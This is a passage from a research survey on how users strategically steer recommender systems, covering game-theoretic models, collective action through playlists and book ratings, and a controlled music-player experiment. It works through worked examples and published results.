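The proof of the general version, Proposition 6.14, works the other way round. The platform starts with a single user model, so its recommendations never depend on what the user does, and the user has no reason to act strategically. The platform then adds a more accurate model, which would give a naive user recommendations they like less. The user distorts their behaviour to avoid this, and the platform's payoff falls. The authors call the example "rather contrived" but consider its principle general: users may rely on a platform's helpful mistakes about them, which a better model can remove.

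Naive users cause neither problem. Under Proposition 6.15, if the platform's recommendations don't jump when its estimate of the user changes slightly, the error in its estimate for a new algorithm is at most

√ε × (2L + 1) × √|B|

where ε is the spacing of the grid of user models, L measures how sharply recommendations react to changes in the estimate, and |B| is the number of possible responses. A grid four times as fine halves the bound. Proposition 6.16 adds that more user models can't lower the platform's payoff when users are naive. This follows directly from an assumption that extra models never hurt as long as behaviour stays fixed, so it mainly confirms that the harm in 6.14 comes from users changing what they do. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry take the contrast as a reason to build algorithms that users have no need to outwit.

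These results also idealise the naive user as someone whose tastes never change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) considers recommenders that alter what people like. Past interactions then don't directly show what a user would have come to prefer under a different recommender. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) notes that tests on logged data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), a live trial on a small share of traffic may also misjudge how a new algorithm would perform at full launch, because the old algorithm has shaped the behaviour of the users and creators in the trial. A company therefore can't conclude that its users were steering just because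 its counterfactual estimates were wrong.

### Reading clicks as messages

A platform might try to recover the lost information by treating clicks as messages. The film service could suspect that a viewer who ignores every comedy likes some of them but doesn't want a feed full of them. The best robots in the cooperative games do something similar. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the ideal pairing as a human who chooses actions partly to convey information and a robot that interprets them accordingly, but notes that computing such strategies exactly is still too slow to do during the interaction.

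Interpreting actions this way is also risky if the person isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal human, who just does the task, with one who teaches, and a literal robot with one that expects teaching. They prove that whenever human and robot share a payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

| Human | Robot |
|---|---|
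| Teaches | Expects teaching |
| Teaches | Literal |
| Literal | Literal |
| Literal | Expects teaching |

Taking a teacher literally is thus a safer mistake than looking for hidden messages in ordinary behaviour.

They then applied both kinds of robot to data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours lost them points. Some of the participants knew that another person would learn from their route. The literal robot identified the point-losing colours more accurately than the robot that expected teaching, even from the routes of people who were trying to teach, although in that group the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that people varied. The teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this variation lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching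 by about ten percentage points, which explains only part of its poor result.

Milli and Dragan also prove that a model that predicts what people do more accurately can be worse for inferring what they want. A platform could improve its click predictions by modelling steering and still end up with a worse idea of its users' tastes.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The model assumes that the strategic user has perfect knowledge of the platform's algorithm and its list of user models, which no ordinary user has, even on X. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry acknowledge that this assumption is strong, but they expect imperfect knowledge to make the effects worse and leave the question to future work. Imperfect knowledge could also reduce the effects, since people who have never thought about the recommender will click naively and leave usable data. Among people who do think about it, mental models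 of the algorithm can vary wildly, as Cen and colleagues observe in their work on measuring strategic behaviour. A company that wanted to correct for steering would then need to know each user's theory of the algorithm as well as their tastes.

The game also has only one user. Real recommenders learn from many people, so a horror fan who ignores good comedies may affect what similar viewers see. But a large population may make the platform's total payoff more predictable. The user in the proof of Proposition 6.13 is almost indifferent between two very different strategies. If tastes vary widely, a tiny change in the algorithm should change the strategies of only the few people who are that close to indifferent. A larger change, like the toxicity filter, could lead many people to change strategies at once.

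Propositions 5.4, 6.13 and 6.14 are existence results. They show that things go wrong for some users, algorithms or sets of user models, and the proofs use examples chosen to produce the failure. The propositions don't show how often a company would meet such a case. Finding out would require knowing how many users steer and how much their behaviour changes when the algorithm does.

It is odd for a theory about changing algorithms to assume that the platform commits to one. The user treats the announced algorithm as permanent, yet the failed estimates matter only because the company is considering replacing it. A user who expected regular updates might steer the algorithm less, or click on a few good comedies in case a later version could use those clicks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses the order, so that users commit to a pattern of engagement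 and the platform observes it and responds. This seems to better fit someone with settled habits on a service that retrains constantly. Both sides can also learn over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which a human and an assistant share a goal, and proposes a method in which the human rarely changes strategy while the assistant adapts. Even a well-meaning service would struggle to follow a viewer who changed their clicking rules every week.

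## A model of users who signal which group they belong to

The platform in Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's game starts with a fixed list of user models. Real recommenders build theirs from other people's behaviour, so the meaning of one person's click depends on who else clicks. Some users try to exploit this. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), one participant described picking the opposite of what a service recommended so that it would classify them as an MSNBC viewer rather than a Fox News viewer.

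In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) model a population of such users, prompted partly by their own survey of people on TikTok. The users in the model belong to groups with different tastes, and each user wants the platform to place them in the right group.

### A trial phase, then recommendations

The game has three steps:

1. The platform commits to a policy, a rule that turns a record of what someone has watched into the type of content it will recommend to them.
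2. New users go through a "cold start", the period when a recommender knows little about them. The platform shows them random items of every type. Each user knows the policy and decides what share of each type to watch.
3. The platform looks at the record, applies the policy and recommends one type of content from then on.

A user's taste for a type of content, θ, is the probability that they like a given item of that type. Watching an item they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike costs 1, and skipping is worth 0. If a type makes up a share p of the trial and the user watches a share a of it, the expected payoff from that type during the trial is

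p × (2 × min(θ, a) − a)

This is highest when a = θ, which means watching everything one likes and nothing else, as a naive user does. Someone who likes 90% of a type but watches all of it gets 0.8p instead of 0.9p, because they also watch the 10% they dislike.

The recommendation phase then adds w × θ for whichever type the platform recommends. The future weight w equals δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the user's discount factor, so w grows without limit as users become more patient.

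The number of items a user watches is partly luck and follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that a user watches no items of a given type during the trial is e^(−p × a), so some users have tastes that don't show up in what they watched.

Haupt and colleagues give the platform the same payoff as the user. The platform sells no advertising and aims only to recommend what people like. The model therefore has no conflicts of interest, which economists usually blame for problems in strategic communication.

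### Taking views at face value

The paper compares two kinds of platform. The first assumes that views reveal tastes, so that people who skip half of the cookery videos dislike half of them. It chooses the best policy on that assumption, while users respond to the policy strategically. Haupt and colleagues call the stable result a naive platform equilibrium. The second platform knows the true distribution of tastes and chooses its policy anticipating how users will respond. Theorem 4.1 shows that this strategy-aware platform produces at least as much total welfare as the naive one, since it could always adopt the naive platform's policy. But it has to learn people's tastes from something other than the views they choose strategically, and most platforms have little such data.

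Theorem 3.2 concerns a face-value platform that recommends at least two types of content. Suppose that nobody is exactly indifferent between those types and that all tastes lie strictly between 0 and 1. Then, if users care enough about the future, honest viewing by everyone is not an equilibrium.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a benefit that grows with w. A user who skips one type of content entirely gives up a limited amount of enjoyment during the trial. If skipping makes the platform more likely to recommend their favourite type, they gain C × w later, where C is a positive constant. For example, if skipping reduces enjoyment by 0.3 and C is 0.1, skipping is worthwhile once w exceeds 3, which corresponds to a discount factor above 0.75. The theorem doesn't imply that every group will distort its viewing.

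According to Theorem 3.4, when there are exactly two types of user, distortion can also hurt other members of the same group. If one group distorts its viewing, any member of that group would do at least as well if the other members watched honestly, though there may be no difference. Distortion makes the group's tastes look more extreme than they are, so the platform may fail to recognise a member whose record looks ordinary.

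### A minority that skips what it likes

The paper illustrates these ideas with a majority and a minority who both like mainstream content. Its printed numbers are unreliable because the formula for the minority's share makes the minority more than half of all users (57% if people like nine in ten mainstream items), and the payoffs don't match the stated policy. The numbers that follow are recalculated using the same model.

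Let the future weight be 1.8, and let the three types of content appear equally often in the trial. The tastes are:

| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users (55%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority users (45%) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose minority users skip all mainstream videos. A platform that takes this behavior at face value infers that minority users dislike mainstream videos, and that anyone who watches one belongs to the majority. It recommends minority content to anyone who has watched a minority video, even if they have also watched a mainstream one. It recommends majority content to anyone who has watched only majority or mainstream videos.

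The remaining users have empty records. The trial is so short that even someone who watched everything would see only one video on average, and about 74% of minority users and 53% of majority users finish with an empty record. The platform estimates that minority content is slightly better for these users, with an expected value of 0.480 against 0.467 for majority content, so it shows them minority content too.

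A minority user who skips mainstream videos gets 0.3 from minority videos during the trial and is then certain to receive minority content:

0.3 + 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.92

Watching mainstream videos honestly would add another 0.3 during the trial. But it would also create a 19% chance of finishing with a mainstream video on record and no minority video, in which case the platform would recommend majority content, which this user never likes. The total is

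0.6 + 0.808 × 1.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.909

Skipping is slightly better, so every minority user skips.

If everyone watched honestly instead, the platform would learn that both groups like mainstream videos and would recommend them to anyone whose group it couldn't identify. A minority user would then get 0.6 + 1.62 = 2.22, the most they could get, and would have no reason to skip.

Honest viewing and skipping are both equilibria, and users' expectations can decide which one occurs. A false rumour could spread, on a platform that had learned from honest viewers, that watching mainstream videos marks a person as a majority user. If minority users believed it and stopped watching those videos, the rumour would become true once the platform learned from the new data. One user can't reverse this by watching honestly, because one person's record barely affects what the platform learns about the group.

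Theorem 3.2 doesn't apply to this example because some tastes are exactly 0 or 1 and minority users like mainstream and minority content equally. Honest viewing therefore persists, no matter how patient users are.

### Who loses

Majority users lose more than minority users in this example, although they watch honestly throughout. Their average payoff falls from 2.30 to 1.48 because the 53% with empty records receive minority content they never like.

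Views of mainstream videos become a perfect marker of group membership, since only majority users watch those videos. They also become a worse guide to taste, because minority users like the videos just as much. A company that checked only how well views sorted its users into groups might think its data had improved.

The example also shows how little Theorem 3.4 guarantees. The theorem covers a user who keeps skipping while the others become honest, and that user gets 1.92 whether or not the others skip. The others' skipping harms a minority user who would rather watch honestly. That user gets 1.909 instead of 2.22.

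Haupt and colleagues also claim that minority users watch more of their own group's content than they like, and so behave more stereotypically than they really are. That doesn't happen in this version, because a user who skips mainstream videos is already sure to receive minority content and would gain nothing by watching minority videos they dislike.

Over-watching does appear if the minority is much smaller. If it is 5% and nothing else changes, the platform recommends majority content to everyone it can't place. Minority users then watch every minority video, including those they dislike, to improve their chances of being identified. This raises their payoff from 1.020 to 1.026. They have no reason to skip mainstream videos, though, because the platform would also recommend majority content to a user with an empty record. The two distortions that the paper attributes to one minority therefore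 occur in separate cases.

### Why shared goals are not enough

When both sides have the same payoff, steering can't hurt the platform in Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's model, and teaching can't hurt the literal robot in Milli and Dragan's. Haupt and colleagues also give both sides the same payoff, but everyone in their example can end up worse off.

Milli and Dragan's literal robot interprets actions as an honest person would have meant them, even after the human starts to teach. The platform in the example instead updates its interpretation based on how its users behave as a group. When minority users skip mainstream videos, the platform infers that similar users dislike those videos, and it treats the next user differently. Each user responds sensibly to the current policy, but their combined responses supply the data that justify it.

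Better knowledge of tastes would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the platform learned that minority users like the mainstream videos they skip. It would then recommend mainstream content to people with empty records, which suits both groups. Majority users would do very well. But only they would watch the mainstream videos, so the platform would still respond to those views with majority content, and minority users would keep skipping to avoid it.

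To stop this, the platform must commit in advance to ignoring views of mainstream content when it sorts users into groups, even though those views would be informative if the minority kept skipping that content. The strategy-aware platform in the paper can do this because it fixes its policy before users act.

The same recalculation gives these average payoffs:

| | Minority user | Majority user |
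|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches honestly | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Minority skips; platform takes views at face value | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| Minority skips; platform knows true tastes but makes no commitment | 1.92 | 2.34 |
| Platform recommends mainstream content to everyone | 2.22 | 2.25 |

The last row adapts a comparison from the paper. When nearly everyone likes mainstream content, a platform that doesn't personalise can do better than one that personalises using distorted data. Not personalising wouldn't work for groups with no common favourite.

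### What depends on the two groups

The proof of Theorem 3.4 relies on there being only two groups, so that users who look less like one look more like the other. If a third group disliked mainstream videos and wanted something else entirely, minority users who skipped those videos might be mistaken for members of that group. The best strategy for minority users would then depend on the sizes and habits of all three groups.

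Even with two groups, the skipping equilibrium in the example holds only for a fairly narrow range of values. Under the stated policy, the minority must make up at least 44.3% of users, or the platform will treat empty records as belonging to the majority. The future weight must be at least about 1.74 for skipping to be worthwhile. Above about 1.88, majority users distort their viewing too, by watching mainstream videos they dislike to avoid being mistaken for the minority.

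A longer trial would also help. If it were twice as long and the future mattered as much as before, watching mainstream videos honestly would add 0.6 to a minority user's enjoyment, while the resulting worse recommendations would reduce it by only about 0.40. They would watch even if everyone else skipped. Fear of one misleading click is therefore most plausible for new accounts, or on services where users think a few actions count heavily.

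Minorities can get poor recommendations without any strategic behaviour. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a well-meaning platform that sees only a noisy measure of which of two groups each user belongs to. If the errors follow the same bell curve in both groups, the share of users who receive minority content is smaller than the minority itself, and it shrinks further as the noise grows. If the errors differ between groups, that share can be anywhere from zero to twice the minority's size.

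Haupt extends the first result to all errors that are symmetric between the groups, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, if 10% of users are in the minority and a test correctly identifies 95% of each group, 14% of users get minority content.

The doctoral thesis *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (Haupt, 2025) raises the possibility that strategic users can cause a platform to misclassify one group more often than another. In its worked example, minority users skip content so that the platform never mistakes them for the majority, but the platform mistakes many majority users for the minority. As a result, 74% of users receive minority content, although the minority is only 45% of the population. Judging by how often minority content appears, the minority would seem to be doing well.

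*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) describes another way a minority can lose out when everyone is honest. Many recommenders fill gaps in their data by looking for a few broad patterns across all users and items. If the platform has explored too little, this method can discard the minority's pattern and recommend popular items to its members instead. Poor recommendations for a minority are therefore not evidence that its members were hiding their tastes.

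### What users know about the policy

Haupt and colleagues assume that users understand the policy perfectly, but acknowledge that real users rely on "folk theories." In the worked example, skipping beats honest viewing by only 0.011, so a minority user who slightly underestimated the penalty for watching mainstream content would watch it. A user who overestimated the penalty would skip that content even on a platform that had no such penalty. The direction of people's mistakes matters more than their average size, because a mistake that users share can change what the platform learns.

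People in different groups may also make different mistakes. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models applicants for something like a loan who can't see the scoring rule and infer it from their peers' results. A group can learn how a feature affects the score only if that feature varies among its members. Although the decision-maker in this model chooses the rule that produces the most total improvement in applicants' true quality, one group's quality can still get worse. Bechavod and colleagues rule this out in some cases, such as when the groups find it about equally hard to change their features or when the information available to them hardly overlaps.

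Disclosing more of the policy doesn't necessarily reduce inequality. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025), two groups see a noisy version of a scoring rule, and one group can change its features more easily. If people take the noisy version at face value, that group can end up worse off because it puts more effort into features that hardly count. If people combine the information sensibly with their prior beliefs, the gap between the groups is often smallest when the rule is only partly transparent. These results may not carry over to feeds, because everyone in the model wants a higher score, whereas users want different things from a feed.

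Research on minority users of TikTok suggests that many fall far short of the perfect knowledge and control they have in the model. Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022), in *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, found that LGBTQ+ users enjoyed the app but felt they could never fully control how it represented them. *We're not all construction workers* (2024), based on interviews with 19 Latinx users and a survey of 59 people, reports that participants worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but stereotyped content kept interrupting them. Neither finding shows that minority users skip mainstream videos they like. To test that, researchers would need to know what people enjoy as well as what they watch, and whether their viewing changes when they believe it no longer affects their feed.

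## Models of impulsive users and of users acting together

The strategic viewer in Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's repeated game sticks indefinitely to a plan to ignore every comedy, however good, and does so alone. Neither assumption fits everyone. Many people open an app intending to spend five minutes and stay for an hour, and some organise campaigns to like a post so that strangers will see it.

### When impulse keeps people watching

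*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one tempts it. System 2 is reflective, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but it can leave only after an item that doesn't tempt System 1.

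The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1, which the paper calls moreishness.

System 2 enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It is then done, but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to system 2, and each one costs it W. Therefore:

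value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, except in the last row, where the content holds system 2's interest for longer:

| Content | Length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 6 |
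| Very moreish (p = 0.9) | 19 | 1 |
| At the limit (p = 10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Not moreish, more interesting (q = 13/14) | 14 | 14 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two 14-item visits apart, although one gives the user more than twice as much value as the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that produces the longest visits gives the user exactly zero value. Engagement rises steadily as moreishness increases to that level, and the user quits if it increases any further.

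Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because what tempts system 1 may also please system 2. If v rises with moreishness, say as 2 + 0.4p, the user does best at p = 0.5, where a visit has 11 items and is worth 11. Longer visits indicate a better result for the user up to that point and a worse one after it. The longest visits, of about 24 items, come at p ≈ 0.93 and are again worth nothing.

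The platform in this model tries to make users happy and treats long visits as evidence that it has succeeded, which would be correct if system 1 played no part. Users don't try to steer the recommender, because system 2 anticipates its own lapses but doesn't consider what the platform will learn from them. System 2's main defence is to stay away, which is an ambiguous signal because people also stay away from apps that bore them.

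### A user who can refuse but not stop

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, gives system 2 more control. System 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides only how long the engagement lasts. In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a certain singer. The listener can decline the singer's songs, but once one starts, autoplay continues and the work suffers.

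The game runs as follows:

1. Users commit to a strategy, which is a probability of accepting each kind of item.
2. The algorithm recommends an item. It wants as much engagement time as possible, and it knows how common each type of user is and what strategy each type follows.
3. System 2 accepts or refuses. If it accepts, system 1 sets the duration, and the user receives a reward that doesn't depend on the duration.
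4. The algorithm uses the acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of the user's type, then recommends the next item.

Shirali solves the game for two kinds of item. Everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, here the singer. Some users, like the listener at work, get a higher reward from the other kind, while the rest prefer the singer. The algorithm's best response is a weighted vote among the types it might be facing. A type counts in favour of the singer if

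(chance of accepting the singer × time spent on the singer) > (chance of accepting calm music × time spent on calm music)

If the singer keeps people listening twice as long as calm music does, listeners who always accept calm music must refuse the singer more than half the time before their choices count against the singer.

If these listeners are numerous enough, the algorithm opens with calm music and they lose nothing by steering. Suppose they refuse to listen to the singer and the singer's fans refuse to listen to calm music. Opening with the singer gets the platform 2 units of time from each fan, and opening with calm music gets it 1 unit from each of the others. Calm music therefore becomes the default once its listeners make up two-thirds of the audience.

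### The burden of alignment

Below that share, the listener hears the singer first and has to give something up to change the recommendations. Shirali defines the burden of alignment as the shortest horizon over which users must plan to steer the algorithm. A user's horizon is 1/(1 − δ), where δ is their discount factor, so a listener with δ = 0.9 has a horizon of 10 recommendations.

Let R be the reward from calm music and r the smaller reward from the singer. Accepting the singer every time gives r at each step. Refusing once gives nothing now but R at every later step, because the singer's fans never refuse the singer and a single refusal therefore reveals the listener's type. Refusing pays only if

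horizon > R/(R − r)

The paper gives no numerical example, but its formulas give a critical horizon of 10 when R is 1 and r is 0.9. A listener who refuses loses 0.9 now and gains 0.1 on each later recommendation, and so needs nine later recommendations to break even.

A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time. The algorithm can't tell this listener from a fan and keeps recommending the singer, so the listener loses 0.1 on every recommendation in the session. A listener with a longer horizon takes a loss once and then hears calm music. Shirali describes the short-sighted user as aligned to the algorithm's objective, even though users move first in this game.

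A long critical horizon doesn't mean that users suffer much. If the singer were worth 0.99, the critical horizon would be 100, but a listener who gave in would lose only 0.01 each time. If the singer were worth 0.2, a horizon of 1.25 would be enough. In this model, people fail to steer away from content that is nearly as good as what they want, but easily refuse content they consider almost worthless. This is hard to reconcile with the regret many people feel about their time online, probably because the model gives system 2 full control over whether to engage. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has much less self-control.

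### What a small costly signal changes

Shirali then lets the user send a signal that costs a little effort and brings no direct benefit, such as clicking a small button to show disinterest. If c is the cost and k is how many times longer the tempting item holds people, the condition becomes

horizon > (R − r/k + c)/(R − r)

With R = 1, r = 0.9, k = 2 and c = 0.05, the critical horizon falls from 10 to 6. The listener clicks when the singer comes up and still accepts just under half of the time. This is worth about 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, compared with 0.9 for accepting every time, so the listener gives up 0.5 instead of 0.9 and recovers that loss over five later recommendations.

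The click identifies the listener's type to the algorithm, but an algorithm that maximises engagement would keep recommending the singer to a type that always accepted. The listener must also commit to refusing the singer more than half of the time, so that the singer produces less engagement than calm music.

For the same reason, the signal helps least with the most tempting content. If the singer held people ten times as long, the listener could accept only a tenth of the time, and the click would reduce the critical horizon only from 10 to 9.6. If the singer held people more than eighteen times as long, the click would do more harm than good.

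### Engaging on other people's behalf

Each player in Shirali's game represents a whole type of user. When listeners at work change their strategy, they all change it together, and the algorithm has information about the change. If only one person who preferred calm music refused the singer, the algorithm would have no data linking that refusal to a taste for calm music. The model assumes that users coordinate but doesn't explain how.

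Fedorova and colleagues study deliberate coordination among users. Their work was prompted by TikTok campaigns in which users engaged with marginalised authors' work to counter what they saw as suppression. In a 2025 survey of 100 American adults accompanying their model, 32 said they had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

The recommender in the model uses collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from the behaviour of similar people. This method can discard a minority's pattern of taste, and in the model it does so when the pattern is weaker than a cut-off. Majority users can try to save the pattern by rating an item they don't care about themselves. A rating in the model stands for any kind of engagement.

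Suppose a book site has 100 popular books with 1,000 fans each, and every fan rates that book 1 and everything else 0. Another 100 readers like only one niche book and rate it 1. The strength of each book's rating pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is about 32 for each popular book and 10 for the niche one. If the recommender drops patterns weaker than 20, it ignores the niche book and offers its readers popular books they don't like.

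If ten fans of each popular book, or 1% of the majority, rate the niche book 0.8, the strength of its pattern rises to about 27. This figure includes a small deduction because those fans also like other books. The recommender then keeps the pattern and recommends the niche book to its 100 readers.

Fedorova and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee success when the minority's patterns all start below the cut-off. The helpers' rating, η (eta), must be lower than the rating any majority user gives their own favourite, or the recommender might start offering the niche book to the majority. The boost must also satisfy

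cut-off² < min(M², η²N + S) − η × √n × A

where N is the number of helpers, S is the sum of the squared ratings the item already has, M is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, n is the number of popular items, and A is the highest total rating that the helpers give to any one popular item. In the example, the right-hand side is 740 − 80 = 660, comfortably above 400.

The last term penalises helpers who resemble each other. If all 1,000 were fans of the same popular book, the recommender would treat the niche book as part of that book's pattern. The strength of the niche book's own pattern would fall to about 8, less than if nobody had helped, and the recommender would offer its readers the popular book instead. A campaign within one fan community may therefore achieve less than an equally large campaign that draws on many communities.

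### Who gains and what the platform loses

The niche readers gain and the majority users keep their favourites, so nobody is worse off. Minority readers with other tastes still get books they don't like. The helpers' own recommendations don't improve, so they need to care at least slightly about the people they are helping to have a reason to take part.

Slight concern is enough only because the model assumes that people lose nothing by helping. In the example, 100 readers gain 1 each and 1,000 people help, so the campaign does more good than harm only if each helper loses less than 0.1. Five hundred helpers would also have been enough, so each of the 1,000 has a reason to leave the work to the others.

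The platform benefits under both objectives that Fedorova and colleagues examine. If it wants to recommend what people like, it does better because more people get what they like. If it wants engagement, it gains the helpers' extra ratings, 800 units in the example, because every rating counts as a benefit, including ratings by people with no interest in the book. The recommendations improve, but the data become a less accurate measure of the helpers' own tastes.

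To test the idea under looser conditions, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using data on 85,238 Goodreads users. They then retrained it on data in which a collective had added books by ten neglected authors to their shelves. Before retraining, the model recommended Allan Stratton's book to 2 of the 21 test readers who had shelved it. Afterwards, it recommended the book to all 21 in two of the three altered versions and to 19 in the other. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

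However, the collective was very large, containing 80% of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. The accuracy figure is also weak evidence that other readers were unaffected, because the incorrect options in that test were random books and would seldom have included any of the ten.

### Small groups and playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, test much smaller groups. In their simulation, fans of a little-known artist each add the same new song to one of their playlists. The recommender learns from all the playlists which songs tend to follow which, and suggests songs to other people. It is a model that the streaming service Deezer has used for its customers, trained here on Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017.

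The fans influence the recommender mainly by choosing where to put the song in their playlists. One method places it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Because few other playlists contain that rare song, a single addition can be enough for the recommender to learn that the new song comes next. Another method, which suits larger groups, places the new song just before a song that many of the fans' playlists share.

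Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the recommender suggests the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans control:

| Share of playlists the fans control | Best fixed position | Random position | After the rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% | 0.07 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

Amplification peaked at about 25 for groups with 0.025% of the playlists (roughly 250 playlists). That was 40 times as many recommendations as an average song got with the same number of appearances in the data. The song's reach was still modest, at about 0.6% of playlists (25 times 0.025%). For groups with 2% of the playlists, placing the song before a common one gave an amplification of about 10, compared with 1.8 for a typical song that appeared as often.

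To find the rarest songs, fans need to know how often each song appears across the platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner substituted public stream counts from 2024 for this information. A group with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, but a group with 0.1% achieved only about half.

The recommender's accuracy hardly changed, and the songs that lost recommendations ranged from obscure to popular. But the study measures exposure, not whether listeners who were recommended the song enjoyed it. It also covers only one campaign. If the fans of thousands of artists used the same trick, they would compete for a limited number of recommendations, and popular artists, who have more fans, could use it too.

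The fans' data are mostly accurate, since the fans presumably like the song they put in their playlists. Only the song's position is strategic, and it gives the recommender false information about which songs go together.

### What decides whether steering works

Whether a single user can steer the platform depends on which part of the user controls the action the platform learns from. Shirali's listener can steer it because refusing is a reflective decision. If the impulsive system 1 also controlled whether to engage, as it often does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, planning further ahead wouldn't help, because the user couldn't carry out the plan.

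The strategic user in the one-user repeated game counts only long-run payoffs, so such a user would look far enough ahead to exceed any critical horizon in Shirali's model. The film service in that game earns more clicks when its viewer steers, whereas the music service gets half as much time per recommendation from a listener who steers successfully. The music service therefore has a reason to make refusing harder, for example by starting songs automatically, though the model doesn't include that response.

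A group's success depends mostly on how much time and effort participation takes and how the recommender combines people's data. Adding a song to a playlist takes seconds, while sitting through videos they dislike takes people much longer. The playlist results show that agreeing on a goal isn't enough, since fans who all put the song in the same position achieved almost nothing.

Coordination might also help the minority users in Haupt and colleagues' model, who skip mainstream videos they like. They could return to the better, honest equilibrium if they all started watching those videos again at the same time.

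## Controlled experiments on people who know what is measured

Every model of strategic users assumes that people act on what they believe about an algorithm. This is hard to check on a working music service, because what listeners do today changes what they hear tomorrow. Someone who starts skipping more may be trying to influence the algorithm, or may just be getting worse songs. An experimenter can separate these explanations by telling people different things about the algorithm while picking the songs at random.

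### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues built a music player for this purpose. They registered their main analyses in advance and recruited 750 people from an online panel. After excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour, they had 657 participants, although their regression tables list 660.

The experiment ran like this:

1. Half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their behaviour and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music the general population likes.
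2. Everyone listened for five minutes, using the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it.
3. Participants then read one of three messages. One said that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. The third said nothing about what counted.
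4. Everyone listened for another five minutes.

The player picked songs at random from 196 hits, whatever the participants did. Pairing each of the two descriptions with each of the three messages made six groups, which differed only in what they had read.

The table shows average changes in the second session. The first two columns compare people with those whose message didn't mention what counted, and the last compares people who expected recommendations with those who didn't.

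| | Told that likes count | Told that listening time counts | Expecting recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | About a fifth shorter |
| Spread of listening times | Perhaps smaller | Perhaps larger | About a quarter smaller |

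People liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average if they thought likes counted and 6.4 if they thought listening time did. Cen and colleagues report this difference as 80% more in the paper's text and 1.9 times as many in the abstract. The ratio of the means is 1.83, and the regression estimates that don't adjust for the first session imply about 1.88, so the two reported figures may come from different calculations. In an earlier draft, they applied the 1.9 only to people who expected recommendations.

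The messages affected whether people used the buttons at all. Among participants who read nothing about what counted, 15% rated at most one song, compared with 4% of those told that likes counted and 23% of those told that listening time counted. Expecting recommendations hardly changed the share who rated almost nothing, but it raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%.

Part of that rise occurred because sessions lasted five minutes, so people who skipped more heard more songs and had more chances to rate one. Per song heard, the promise of recommendations did not significantly increase ratings, whereas both messages still had clear effects. Cen and colleagues write that the per-song results leave their interpretation unchanged, but the results do weaken one part of it, because people who expected recommendations may have moved through the songs faster without becoming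 readier to rate each one. Moving faster could still be strategic, since sampling many songs is a quick way to teach an algorithm, but it is also natural after reading that a study is about discovering music.

### The null results

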